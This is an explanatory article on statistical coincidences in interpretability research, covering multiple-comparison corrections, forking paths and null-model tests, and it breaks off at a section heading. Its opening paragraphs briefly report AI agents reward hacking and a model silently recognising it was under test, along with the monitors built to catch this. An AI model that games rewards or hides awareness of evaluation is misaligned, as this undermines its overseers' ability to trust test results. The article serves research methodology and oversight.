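# Numerical coincidences in interpretability research and how to guard against them

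## What is measured inside a model, and what counts as a coincidence

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what information a neural network's internal numbers carry and how the network gets from its input to its output. Most of this work now concerns language models, which read text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and predict the next token. Researchers look for structure in the numbers a model computes. They have reported right angles between unrelated concepts, months of the year arranged in a circle, a shared geometry across separately trained models, and small groups of components that appear to do one job. Some of these findings have survived hard tests, but others turned out to come from the method of measurement or to appear in networks that had learned nothing.

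Mistakes here have practical consequences because developers have begun to use internal measurements for safety. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes detectors that flag, in real time, when an AI agent earns its score by cheating. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, presents a tool that translates a model's internal state into English. During an audit before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool found signs that the model had recognised it was being tested without saying so. The tool's training does not explicitly reward faithful translations, so the auditors checked these findings by other methods. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) reports that Anthropic runs monitors in production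 based on tools that put internal activity into words. They are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

### Activations, directions and features

When a language model processes a text, each layer computes a list of numbers, called an activation, for each token. People can't interpret the raw list by reading it. Llama 2 7B, which Meta released in 2023, has 32 layers, and each activation has 4,096 numbers. Researchers can treat these numbers as the coordinates of a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions, or equivalently as a vector, an arrow from the origin to that point.

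At the end of the network the model has to turn its last activation into a prediction. For this it holds one vector per token in its vocabulary, the token's unembedding vector. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, write the step as

P(y | x) = softmax(emb(x) · unemb(y))

where x is the text so far, emb(x) is the final activation, and y is a candidate for the next token. The dot stands for multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. This gives every candidate a score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one. After "He is the", the token "king" is a likely continuation if its unembedding vector has a large product with the activation.

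Cosine similarity is a standard measure of how well two vectors u and v line up. It is their dot product u · v divided by the product of their lengths, so it compares only their directions. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

Much of interpretability is about directions. The classic example comes from word embeddings, an older technique that gives each word one fixed vector. Subtracting the vector for "queen" from the vector for "king" gives roughly the same result as subtracting "woman" from "man", so adding the same vector seems to change the gender of any noun. Gender is then a feature, a property of the input that the network represents. The linear representation hypothesis is the general claim that networks represent features as directions in activation space. On this view, an activation is a sum of vectors, one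 for each feature present, and the vectors for independent features are almost at right angles to one another. *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure* (2026) notes that the hypothesis would explain why several of the field's main tools work.

The strong form of the hypothesis, which covers all features, has counterexamples, and hardly anything could refute the weak form, which covers only some, because a feature that fails the test may not be one it covers. Lee and colleagues counted 11 new papers that used the phrase in 2023 and 447 in 2025, and in a large share of the work they reviewed, researchers assume the hypothesis to justify a method. They propose that any such claim should name the model, the place in the model, the feature and the data. Naming the data matters because results can differ between datasets. GloVe, a set of word vectors from 2014, got 75% on tests of the form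 "a is to b as c is to what?" but below 30% on a larger benchmark of the same kind.

### Tools for finding structure

A probe is a simple model that researchers train to predict a label from activations. In one well-known case, researchers trained a network on move sequences from the board game Othello. Probes for whether a square held a black or a white stone were right only 62–75% of the time. Probes for whether the stone belonged to the player to move or to the opponent reached 99% at the fourth layer. A gap that large is hard to explain by chance, but it also shows how much a probe's accuracy can depend on the label the analyst chooses.

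High accuracy shows that information is available in the activations, but not that the network uses it. To find out whether it does, a researcher has to change the activations and see whether the output changes.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE), which needs no labels, is a second network trained to rebuild the activations of the first from a few active entries in a large dictionary of directions. Researchers hope that each entry matches one feature. In the small model Pythia-70M, they found an entry for words beginning with "w". In Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic found one for the Golden Gate Bridge, and when its researchers turned that entry up, the model's answers drifted towards the bridge. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, point out that SAEs and probes are themselves products of training. These tools can therefore introduce structure too.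 Shone and Dunlap instead work with the network's own neurons, each of which adds one fixed vector to the activations, scaled by how strongly the neuron fires.

Principal component analysis (PCA) lets us plot points from a space with too many dimensions to draw. It finds the direction along which a set of points varies most, then the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to the first, and so on. Plotting the points along the first two directions gives a two-dimensional picture. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) plotted a language model's vectors for the twelve months this way in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, and the months lay in calendar order around a loop.

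A circuit is a subset of the network's components that carries out one behaviour. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) gives induction heads as an example. Given the sequence ABABA, a model can predict B because some components locate an earlier A and others pick up the token that followed it. Even this popular example covers only part of the route from input to output, because it leaves out how the model recognises the repeating pattern.

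### Patterns that are real and still mislead

A numerical coincidence is a real pattern in the numbers that does not support what people conclude from it about the network. The arithmetic is correct, and anyone who repeats the calculation on the same data will get the same result. Such patterns have three sources: chance combined with selection, the method or the space in which it works, and structure already in the input.

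The standard illustration of chance combined with selection is a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The usual analysis flagged spots in its brain as predicting the emotional content of the photographs. The neuroscientists had tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the exercise on BERT, an older Google language model, with all its weights set at random. The experiment ran 300 sentences from film reviews through the network and correlated every principal component at every layer with whether the review was positive. Some of the correlations passed the customary threshold, which chance alone passes one time in twenty. According to the paper, they would probably not survive a correction for the number of tests. But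 an article that showed only the components that passed would appear to report the discovery of a sentiment feature.

Some patterns are to be expected in any high-dimensional space. Two random directions in a space of d dimensions typically have a cosine similarity about 1/√d away from zero. For 4,096 dimensions that is 0.016, which puts the angle between them within about a degree of a right angle. So if a researcher finds that the direction for gender is nearly perpendicular to the direction for French, two arbitrary directions would have given the same result. Lee and colleagues recount how this observation weakened a prominent claim about perpendicular concepts. Methods of analysis can also return results whether or not there is something to find. PCA returns a first component for any cloud of points, and an SAE returns a dictionary for any set of activations.

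Structure in the input is the subtlest source of coincidence, because the pattern it produces is a real property of the trained network. The circle of months is the best example. Karkada and colleagues observed that how often two months occur together in text depends on the interval between them and hardly at all on which months they are. They proved that this regularity is enough to produce a circle. The circle appears even in simple word embeddings, which learn only from counts of which words occur near each other. Related arguments explain why historical years form a smooth curve and why a probe can read the latitude and longitude of cities. A circle in a large language model therefore does not establish that the model uses it for calendar arithmetic. The model might still do so, since some earlier work suggests that a circular layout helps with questions such as which month comes five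 months after November. Showing that it does would require an experiment on what the network does with the circle.

A remedy for one of these sources can be useless against another. Fresh data will usually expose a lucky correlation, but the right angles will reappear in every new sample, and so will the circle of months, as long as people write about the seasons as they do now. Correcting for the number of tests won't remove either pattern.

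### Why interpretability is exposed

Researchers can measure an enormous number of things inside a model. Llama 2 7B computes 131,072 activation entries for every token it reads, not counting those inside its layers. Its vocabulary of 32,000 tokens gives about 512 million pairs of unembedding vectors, so a relation that holds by accident for one pair in a million will appear about 500 times. The number of possible circuits is far larger, because a circuit can be any subset of the connections between a model's components. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, counts 32,491 such connections in GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that is tiny by present standards. The number of possible subsets of those connections has 9,781 digits.

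Analyses are also quick to repeat. Once the activations are on disk, trying another layer, set of words or measure of similarity takes minutes, and each choice can be defensible. Mahale ran 15,840 combinations of settings, all from published implementations, to search for the circuit that lets GPT-2 small work out which of two people in a sentence is receiving something. Fewer than half of the runs (7,561) led to a claim about the model. The most common claim placed the behaviour mainly in the early layers, and the second most common placed it in the late ones. An analyst who ran only one combination would not have seen this disagreement. This is one author's study of one model and one task, and results for other behaviours may be more consistent.

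In much of science, researchers eventually catch a wrong answer because it conflicts with a known one. Interpretability researchers seldom can, because nobody has a list of what the directions in a language model represent. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of that field, says there is no consensus on how to judge whether an interpretation is complete, minimal or general. It asks statisticians for methods that account for screening thousands of neurons at once. A deeper problem is that the evidence may not single out one answer. Large networks contain redundant pathways, each sufficient to produce the same behaviour, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that for many common questions several incompatible explanations fit the evidence equally well. Statisticians call this a failure of identifiability, and more data of the same kind does not fix it.

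Despite all this, interpretability researchers have an advantage over neuroscientists because they have complete access to what they study. They can record every number in the network, run the same input a thousand times, delete a component or push an activation along a chosen direction and see what changes in the output. Saphra and Wiegreffe stress that the human brain does not allow such rigorous interventions.

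Researchers can also run the identical analysis on a network that should lack the structure they claim to have found, such as one with the same architecture but random weights. If the pattern still appears, training did not produce it. Other versions of this test re-randomise a single block of the network, rotate the activation space at random or use a copy from partway through training. Several of these take no more compute than one run of the model on its inputs.

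*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls the comparison with a random network a low bar. For example, a network with random weights has random vectors for the months, so it will show no calendar circle. The circle in the trained model therefore passes the test easily, whether or not the model computes with it.

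## How unreported analyses make chance look like structure

A network with random weights has no circular representation of the calendar, but an analyst who measures enough of its numbers will find striking patterns. Any large batch of measurements contains a few strong results by chance, and these mislead readers who don't see the rest of the batch.

### P-values and the number of tests

Suppose a researcher correlates one direction in activation space with whether a film review is positive. The correlation is the test statistic, the number that summarises how strong the pattern is. The p-value is the probability of getting a test statistic at least that extreme if the direction is unrelated to whether a review is positive. Many researchers call a result significant when its p-value is below a threshold α, usually 0.05.

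A finding with a p-value of 0.05 can have much more than a 5% chance of being false. If 10 of 1,000 candidate directions carry sentiment, a test that never misses a real one will flag those 10 and, at a threshold of 0.05, about 50 of the other 990. About five in six of the significant results would then be false.

If there is no real pattern, one test avoids a false hit with probability 1 − α, and m independent tests all avoid one with probability (1 − α)^m. The chance of at least one false hit is therefore

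1 − (1 − α)^m

If there is no real effect, the chance of at least one false hit in m independent tests is 1 − (1 − α)^m. With α at 0.05, this is 40% for 10 tests, 64% for 20 and 99.4% for 100. Tests inside a network are rarely independent, because neighbouring layers hold similar activations, so the formula is not exact for them. The average number of false hits is still m × α, but dependent tests tend to produce false hits in clusters, which look more convincing than isolated hits.

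In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) scanned a dead salmon and searched 8,064 voxels, the small blocks into which a scanner divides its image. They used a threshold of 0.001, fifty times stricter than the usual one. On average, about eight voxels would pass that threshold by chance alone. They found 16, including a cluster inside the brain cavity. The cluster arose partly because standard processing blurs the image, which makes neighbouring voxels rise and fall together. When they corrected for the number of tests, no voxel passed, even after they relaxed the corrected threshold from 0.05 to 0.25.

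Every major software package offered this correction, but many neuroscientists did not use it. In the later journal article of the same title, Bennett, Baird and colleagues found that 193 of 260 brain-imaging studies in the 2008 volumes of *NeuroImage* had corrected their results, but only 9 of 42 at one conference poster session had. Many of the uncorrected studies relied on a stricter fixed threshold and a minimum cluster size. Bennett and colleagues objected that researchers used the same cut-offs for 15,000 voxels as for 45,000, which can't be right for both.

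The version with a randomly weighted BERT works the same way. With 300 sentences, a component reaches p = 0.05 with a correlation of only 0.11, which accounts for just over 1% of the variation in the labels. An analyst who checks ten components at each of 12 layers runs 120 tests and should expect about six to pass by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats such hits as the easy case because correcting for the number of tests should remove them. A probe trained on the same random activations also did better than guessing, and that correction will not solve this harder problem.

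### Two corrections, and the number they need

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold, α, by the number of tests, m. With α at 0.05 and 100 tests, a result needs a p-value of 0.0005 or less to pass. The chance that any one noise result passes is then α/m, and the chance that at least one of m passes is at most the sum of these chances, α, whether or not the tests are independent. However, the correction discards many real effects, especially when tests overlap heavily and the effective number of tests is smaller than m.

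The less strict Benjamini-Hochberg correction limits the expected share of false findings among those a researcher reports, for example to 5%. The researcher sorts the p-values from m tests from smallest to largest, finds the largest rank k at which the p-value is no more than (k/m) × 0.05, and accepts the first k results. Suppose the five smallest of ten p-values are 0.001, 0.008, 0.012, 0.019 and 0.04, and the other five are above 0.05. The limits for the first five ranks are 0.005, 0.010, 0.015, 0.020 and 0.025, so the first four results pass, whereas only the first would pass under the Bonferroni correction.

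The Bonferroni and Benjamini-Hochberg corrections both depend on m, the number of tests. If an analyst tests 200 directions in pure noise and reports only the five with the lowest p-values, those p-values will average about 0.005, 0.010, 0.015, 0.020 and 0.025. A reader who sees five tests and applies Benjamini-Hochberg at the 0.05 level with m = 5 will typically accept all of them. Bonferroni with m = 5 lowers the threshold to 0.01, but there is still an 87% chance that at least one of the 200 noise results falls below it. With m = 200, either correction would usually have found none of them significant.

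*The ASA Statement on p-Values* (2016), from the American Statistical Association, asks researchers to disclose how many hypotheses they explored, every analysis they ran and every p-value they computed. According to the association, nobody can draw a valid conclusion from the p-values without at least knowing how many analyses the researcher ran and how they selected the ones they reported.

Correcting for multiple comparisons also doesn't change the estimated size of an effect. If a researcher picks the layer with the highest correlation and reports that correlation from the same data, the figure will be too high on average, because a layer is more likely to be picked when chance has raised its correlation. Bennett and colleagues treat this as a separate error from multiple comparisons.

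### Counting the tries in a numerical coincidence

In physical numerology, the search for formulas that reproduce measured constants, researchers can sometimes count the alternative formulas. One such constant is the fine-structure constant, which sets the strength of the electromagnetic force. NIST, the US standards institute, lists its inverse as 137.035999177, with an uncertainty of 0.000000021. No accepted theory predicts this number, and amateurs and some scientists have proposed many formulas for it.

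Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models eroding science understanding*, collected several of them by an unusual route. They gave a chatbot ten papers from viXra, an archive for work outside the scientific mainstream, and told it to treat them as authoritative. They wanted to show how easily a fluent system can pass off fringe claims as science. One of its answers contained a formula by an author named Pellis, built from the golden ratio φ = 1.618…:

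360φ^−2 − 2φ^−3 = 137.035628

This fails as an exact law because it misses the measured value by nearly 18,000 times the measurement uncertainty. But the miss is only 0.00037, or less than three parts in a million, which looks too close to be chance.

To judge that, we can count the expressions of the form aφ^−b − cφ^−d, where a is a whole number up to 400, c is one up to 10, and b and d run from 1 to 6. Only those with b = 1 or b = 2 can reach 137, since 400φ^−3 is about 94. For b = 1, raising a by one moves the result by 0.618, which gives 1.618 results per unit of the number line. For b = 2 there are 2.618 per unit. With 60 combinations of c and d, the total is (1.618 + 2.618) × 60, or about 254 expressions per unit. Results at least as close to the target as Pellis's lie in a window 0.00074 wide centered on it, so their expected number is 254 × 0.00074, or about 0.19.

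Some of these expressions have the same value. For example, 359φ^−2 − φ^−5 exactly equals Pellis's formula. Leaving out such repeats lowers the expected count to 0.11. The expected count rises again if the searcher would also have accepted a plus sign, or the constant e = 2.718… in place of φ in either term.

| Expressions the searcher would accept | Expressions per unit near 137 | Expected near-misses | Expected near-misses, without repeats |
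|---|---|---|---|
| φ only, minus sign | 254 | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| φ only, plus or minus | 508 | 0.38 | 0.14 |
| φ or e in each term, plus or minus | 1,669 | 1.24 | 0.96 |

With two constants and two signs, we should expect a coincidence this good. Even the smallest family contains a slightly better one, 222φ^−1 − 3φ^−6 = 137.03636. The limits on a, b, c and d are also a judgement, and anyone who sets them after seeing the formula can make it look more or less surprising.

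Pellis also gives a version with a third term, (3φ)^−5. This version comes to 137.035999165, which agrees with the measurement to within its uncertainty. The families in the table would be unlikely to produce a match that close, since a searcher would need roughly 40 million different candidates per unit to expect one by chance. Nobody can say how surprising the match is without knowing how many forms Pellis tried or would have accepted. Another of his formulas, (2706/43) × π × ln 2, comes to 137.035999078, which is within one part in a billion of the measured value but differs from it by almost five times the measurement uncertainty. A search that can produce a false match this close gives little support to the other one.

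Statisticians met the same difficulty in Bode's law, an eighteenth-century rule for the planets' distances from the Sun. The rule adds 4 to each number in the sequence 0, 3, 6, 12, 24 and so on, then divides by 10. This gives 0.4, 0.7, 1.0, 1.6, 2.8, 5.2 and 10.0, in units of the Earth's distance. These values are close to the real distances, except that no planet was known at 2.8. Two later discoveries also fit the rule. Uranus was found at 19.2, close to the predicted 19.6, and the first asteroid at about 2.8. Neptune, discovered after both, did not fit, since it is at 30.1 and the rule gives 38.8.

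I. J. Good in 1969, Bradley Efron in 1971 and Persi Diaconis in 1978 each wrote about whether the fit between Bode's rule and the planets' distances was a coincidence. The answer depends heavily on which other sequences of distances one compares with the real one, and on how many other simple rules would have impressed people. The rule is also more flexible than it looks, because its opening 0 breaks the doubling pattern and serves only to fit Mercury. In *Mendeléeff, Bode, and precognition*, the statistician Anirban DasGupta describes a check that he and Jim Zidek made in 2003. They fitted rules of Bode's type, with two adjustable constants, to other short sequences of numbers. The rules fitted some of the sequences that were not too erratic very well.

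### Forking paths

An analyst can deliberately run a hundred tests and report only the best, which is known as p-hacking or fishing. *The garden of forking paths* (Gelman and Loken, 2013) argues that a less deliberate process is more common. A researcher looks at the data, makes a series of sensible choices and runs one test, but different data would have led to other, equally sensible choices and a different test. The researcher therefore had many ways to reach a significant result despite running only one test.

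Suppose a researcher plots a pattern at ten independent layers, sees that it is clearest at layer 7, and computes a p-value only there. If no layer has a real pattern, that p-value still has about a 40% chance of being below 0.05, the same as if the researcher had computed all ten p-values and reported the smallest.

One of Gelman and Loken's cases is Daryl Bem's 2011 experiment on extrasensory perception, in which students guessed the future position of erotic pictures more often than chance but did no better than chance on other pictures. Critics pointed to all the other comparisons that could have counted as a success. Bem and two co-authors replied that the hypothesis about erotic pictures came from earlier research, not from exploring the data. Gelman and Loken accept this account of his motives but answer that one scientific hypothesis corresponds to many statistical ones. If the students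 had done significantly worse on the erotic pictures, the result could still have fit the theory, with arousal interfering with precognition.

Researchers can fairly be criticised for analyses they never ran, because a p-value is by definition a statement about data that did not occur, so it depends on what they would have done with such data. Gelman and Loken acknowledge that forking paths do little harm when effects are large, samples are big and measurements are precise. Many interpretability results meet that description. For example, no reasonable choice of layer would explain the gap between the two kinds of Othello probe. The danger is greatest for weak correlations, small word lists and patterns that a reader has to judge by eye.

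A typical study of a model's internal geometry involves at least eight choices:

| Choice | Some defensible options |
|---|---|
| Layer | the middle one, the last one, an average over several |
| Token position | the concept word, the last token, the mean over the text |
| Model | another size, another family, before or after fine-tuning |
| Prompt set | bare words, words in sentences, only prompts the model answers correctly |
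| Metric | cosine similarity, dot product, distance |
| Projection | PCA, a trained linear map, a non-linear method |
| Number of components | two, ten, enough to cover 90% of the variance |
| Example to plot | months, weekdays, numbers |

Eight choices with three options each make 3^8 = 6,561 possible analyses. If the data were pure noise, about 328 of them would reach p < 0.05. Deciding which prompts to keep is a data-processing choice, and Gelman argues in *Forking paths come from choices in data processing* (2018) that such choices create forking paths just as the choice of a statistical test does.

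Intervention methods add more choices to the analysis. In activation patching, a researcher copies an activation from one run of the model into another and watches how the output changes. The second run usually has an altered input, which can be produced in several ways. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) cites work by Zhang and Nanda in which the results varied with how the input was altered and how the change was measured, and concludes that measurement choices are part of the evidence for an interpretation.

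Mahale's grid of circuit analyses on GPT-2 small allows a comparison of how much each analysis choice matters. Two runs picked at random led to different claims about the model 73% of the time. Fixing the evaluation metric lowered this to 59%, the largest drop from fixing any single choice. Fixing the prompt template lowered it only to 72%, and fixing the random sample of prompts made almost no difference. The metric also strongly affected whether a run had anything to report. Under one metric, all but 13 of 3,960 runs produced a circuit that met the preset standard, while under another only 877 did. The analyses were still picking up something about the model, because among circuits of equal size, the claims disagreed 27% of the time, compared with 42% for randomly drawn circuits.

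The random seed mattered less than any other choice in this grid, so a researcher who varies only the seed and gets the same answer each time has not tested the choices that mattered more.

### P-values just below the threshold

Readers who don't know how many analyses a team ran can still look for signs of selective reporting in the paper's p-values. If there is no effect, every p-value between 0 and 1 is equally likely, so 80% of those below 0.05 will lie between 0.01 and 0.05. In a study with an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, a common target when planning sample sizes, only about 26% of significant p-values fall in that range. One result at p = 0.03 is weak evidence either way, but a paper in which most results fall between 0.01 and 0.05 gives readers a reason to suspect selective reporting.

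In medicine or psychology, a researcher may have to accept p = 0.03 because more patients or volunteers cost too much. Interpretability researchers have little excuse for stopping there, since they can usually just run the model on more text. Suppose a correlation measured on 300 sentences has p = 0.03. On 1,200 new sentences, a real correlation of the same size would give a p-value of about 0.00001, while one due to chance would usually shrink toward zero. This check requires testing only new sentences. If the researcher tests 300, adds another 300 only when the first result isn't significant, and then tests all 600 together, the false positive rate rises from 5% to about 8%.

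Very small p-values can also be misleading. The standard formulas assume that data points are independent, and tokens from the same text are not. A correlation of 0.03 across 10,000 tokens drawn from 50 texts has a p-value of 0.003 if the analyst counts every token as a separate observation. If the tokens within each text are so alike that there are effectively only 50 observations, the p-value is about 0.8. More tokens from the same 50 texts would lower the first p-value without adding evidence, so the analyst needs more texts.

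## How a null model is built and tested

The standard formulas for p-values require independent data points and a known distribution of chance results. That distribution is often unknown for measurements inside a network. A researcher can instead generate chance results by building null models, which are versions of the system that lack the claimed structure, and analysing each one in the same way as the real system. Comparing the real score with many null scores is a Monte Carlo test.

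### The test step by step

The researcher starts by choosing a test statistic that gets larger as the pattern gets stronger. For a probe, this can be its accuracy on new inputs, and for a circuit, how closely it reproduces the network's behaviour. A claim that the months form a circle needs a number rather than just a plot, such as the share of months that have the same neighbours on the loop as in the calendar.

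The researcher then builds B null versions of the system, runs the whole analysis on each and computes

p = (1 + number of null scores at least as large as the observed one) / (B + 1)

Here is an example with invented scores. A probe predicts from a trained network's activations whether a film review is positive, and it is right 74% of the time. The researcher trains the same kind of probe on 20 networks with random weights and gets these accuracies, in percent:

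57, 58, 59, 60, 61, 61, 62, 62, 63, 63, 64, 64, 65, 66, 66, 67, 68, 69, 70, 75

One of the 20 random networks scores at least 74%, the trained network's score, so p = (1 + 1)/(20 + 1) = 0.095, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05. The trained network scores 24 points above guessing but only 10 points above the random networks' average of 64%.

The added 1 counts the observed score as one of the possible chance results. If the real system is no different from the null versions, its score is equally likely to take any of the B + 1 places in the ranking, so with B = 20 it comes first with probability 1/21. Without the added 1, the researcher would report p = 0 when the observed score came first and p = 0.05 when it came second, so the test would give a false positive 2 times in 21 (9.5%) instead of at most 5% of the time.

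Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, show that leaving out the added 1 can produce many false positives when there are many tests. If a geneticist tests 30,000 genes this way with 1,000 random shuffles each, about 30 genes will get a p-value of exactly zero even if no gene has any effect. No correction for multiple comparisons can remove these false positives, because zero is below every threshold. The same would happen when testing 30,000 entries in an SAE's dictionary.

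The formula is valid for any B, but p can't be smaller than 1/(B + 1), which is 0.048 for B = 20 and 0.0099 for B = 100. A researcher who tests 32 layers separately and applies the Bonferroni correction needs p ≤ 0.05/32, which requires at least 639 null versions. A result that beats all 100 null versions gives p = 0.0099 whether the margin is small or large, so the researcher should report the null scores as well.

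### The main nulls and their questions

Null models differ in what they keep from the original system, so we use them to answer different questions. In the table, an embedding is the vector that represents a token as it enters the network, and the blocks are the layers that then process that vector.

| Null version | What it keeps | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | the network and all its activations | Do the activations carry any information about this label? |
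| Shuffled token vectors | the full set of vectors, with their lengths and angles | Does the pattern depend on which word has which vector? |
| Fully random weights | the architecture and the input text | Did training produce the pattern? |
| Random blocks, trained embeddings | the vectors that enter the network | Did the trained blocks add anything to what the embeddings already held? |
| Random rotation of a layer | every distance and angle within the layer | Is the pattern tied to particular neurons or directions? |
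| Partly trained checkpoints | the architecture and part of the learning | When during training did the pattern appear? |

**Shuffled labels.** A network with random weights can also beat a shuffled-label null, because its activations still depend on the words it reads. If each label belongs to a whole text, the researcher has to shuffle labels between texts, so that all the tokens in a text get the same new label. In *Beyond Participant-Level Cross-Validation*, Alve (2026) simulated health data in which each person contributed many similar recordings and there was no real effect. A test that treated every recording as independent gave false positives in 70–80% of runs at the 0.05 threshold. Shuffling labels between people and redoing the whole analysis reduced this to 2.5–10%.

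A small word list allows few distinct shuffles of the labels. With six words in two groups of three, the labels have only 20 possible arrangements, so the p-value cannot fall below 0.05, however cleanly the groups separate.

A researcher who builds a null model by shuffling token vectors has to decide whether to draw them from the whole vocabulary or only from the words being studied. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (Nava and Wyart, 2026) uses a small tree of concepts as an example: organisms divide into plants and animals, plants into flowers and trees, and animals into birds and fish. Giving these seven words random vectors from the whole vocabulary tests whether any seven words would show the pattern. Shuffling the seven vectors among themselves is stricter, because it keeps the set of related words and tests only whether their arrangement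 follows the tree.

A null model can also replace the concept and keep the vectors unchanged. *Intricacies of feature geometry in large language models* does this with nonsense categories made of unrelated objects.

**Fully random weights.** A network can be randomised in several ways. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) used both the original network before its first training step and a version with new random weights that matched the mean and variance of each trained weight matrix. On several measures the matched version was closer to the trained network, perhaps because training changes the overall scale of the weights. A researcher who compares the trained network only with the network before training may therefore mistake a difference in scale for learned structure.

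Beating random networks is also a weak test, as the circle of months example showed. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026), which compares language models with brain recordings, calls its random networks "a matched reference, not a permutation null". Comparing against them tests whether training adds anything beyond the architecture, the tokenizer and the fitted tool.

A null model with **random blocks and trained embeddings** is useful when the vectors for individual words may already contain the pattern. For example, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* found that a probe can recover much of a city's location from the embeddings alone.

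Randomly rotating a layer's activations leaves every cosine similarity and PCA plot unchanged. For a claim about angles or circles, each null score would therefore equal the observed one, and p would always be 1. Rotation suits claims about individual neurons because it mixes the neurons together. Feeding the rotated activations into the unrotated later layers also tests whether those layers depend on the original directions.

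**Partly trained checkpoints** come from a single training run, so they are not independent draws and a p-value computed from them would mean little. They do help show when a pattern forms. If a pattern is fully formed long before the model can do a task, it can't by itself explain how the model does the task.

### Nulls that are too weak or too strict

Isotropic noise, which spreads equally in all directions, is a typical weak null because activations in trained networks vary much more in some directions than in others. Suppose two directions in a 4,096-dimensional space have a cosine similarity of 0.08. That is five times the typical size for isotropic noise, 0.016, so isotropic noise would almost never produce it. But if nearly all the variance were spread evenly over 100 directions, random vectors with the same spread would typically have cosines about 0.1 from zero, and 0.08 would be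 unremarkable.

*The Geometry of Concepts* (2024) reports that the cloud of directions in an SAE's dictionary is not isotropic. This result alone provides little information, because almost any trained network would pass the same test. The more informative finding is that the variance falls off as a power law, most steeply in the middle layers.

Heap and colleagues tested both a weak null and stronger ones. The weak null replaced each token's embedding with fresh noise every time the token occurred, and automatic explanations of the resulting SAE features scored near chance. Features from random networks, the stronger nulls, scored close to those from the trained network. If the researchers had used only the noise null, they could have concluded that high scores identify learned features.

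Researchers can't always tell in advance which null will be harder to beat. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares trained SAEs with three kinds of SAE in which some parts are fixed, or nearly fixed, at random values. For each kind, it tested two sets of random directions, one isotropic and one with the same covariance as real activations. The covariance-matched directions performed better for one kind and the isotropic directions for the other two. The paper used the better set for each kind as its baseline, which is a sensible rule when several nulls fit the question.

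A null can also be so strict that it hardly varies. *Monte Carlo null models in ecology* gives an example using a table of which finches live on which islands. The score measures how often pairs of species avoid each other's islands.

| What the null keeps fixed | Range of 10,000 null scores | Where the observed score falls |
|---|---|---|
| Only the total number of entries | 4.5–7.9 | below all of them |
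| Row totals | 1.6–4.0 | above nearly all (p = 0.0004) |
| Row and column totals | 2.3–3.6 | above all of them |

Under the loosest null, the finches appear to avoid each other less than chance would predict, and under the other two they appear to do so more. The paper prefers the middle null, because fixing both sets of totals seems to leave too few ways to rearrange the table. The result was still significant under the strictest null, but a null that preserved enough of the table would reproduce the observed score every time, and no effect could be significant.

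How much structure a null should keep depends on the claim. Nava and Wyart found that word2vec, a simple type of word embedding, already arranges concepts by their place in the hierarchy. If someone claims that a large language model has a special mechanism for hierarchies, the null should keep the statistics of which words occur together, so word2vec can serve as the null. If the claim is only that training puts the hierarchy into the vectors, word2vec is too strict a null because it already contains that effect.

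*Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience* criticizes "strawman" null models of brain networks, which leave out well-known facts about the brain. A new measure can then appear significant only because it reflects those facts. In a toy network built for the article, a proposed feature was significant against a null model that preserved only each region's number of connections (p < 0.01), but not against one that also preserved the known clusters of regions (p = 0.36). The article found at least one such circular test in 56% of the studies it evaluated, which extrapolates roughly to more than three thousand affected studies in a decade.

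### Repeating every selection step

If a researcher reports the best of 30 layers, each null run must also be scored by the best of its 30 layers. Suppose that without any real pattern, a probe's accuracy at each layer varies around 50% with a standard deviation of 2 points, independently of the other layers. The researcher finds 54.5% at the best layer. The best of 30 null layers averages 54.1% and reaches 54.5% or more in 31% of null runs, so the correct p-value is 0.31. Comparing the result with null scores from that layer alone would wrongly give p = 0.012. To pass at 0.05, the best layer would need about 55.9%.

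Neighbouring layers in a real network are not independent, so the inflation is usually smaller than this, but the researcher does not need to estimate it. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, compare two models by the highest similarity between any layer of one and any layer of the other. For each null run, they shuffle the inputs of one model, apply the same shuffle to all its layers and take the maximum again. Using the same shuffle preserves the relations between layers, so the null maxima include the right amount of inflation. Correcting each pair of layers separately and then taking the highest corrected score does not work, because selecting the highest score still inflates the result. Statisticians have known this method of using null maxima since 1993 as the maxT procedure. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*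 (2026) has since adopted it to compare models.

Skipping this step led to more false positives in Alve's simulations. When the analysis chose the best of eight methods, 24% of tests gave a false positive if the null runs used only the winning method, compared with 4% if every null run repeated the search. Each rate comes from only 25–30 simulated datasets, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the theory predicts such a gap.

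The rule also covers the choice of example. If an analyst looks at months, weekdays and numbers and publishes whichever makes the best circle, each null run must score all three and keep the best. This requires a written criterion for "best", since a computer can't repeat a choice that someone made by eye. The test also can't correct for choices the analyst made while developing the analysis. For those, Alve recommends preregistration and data not used in that development.

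Shuffling labels or rotating a layer takes little compute because it reuses stored activations. Comparing an SAE against random networks can take much more, because each network needs a newly trained SAE. Heap and colleagues trained theirs on 100 million tokens for each version of the model and each layer they studied. At that scale, a researcher may have enough compute for a few comparisons but not for the 20 null runs needed to reach p < 0.05.

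### Four ways an explanation can fail

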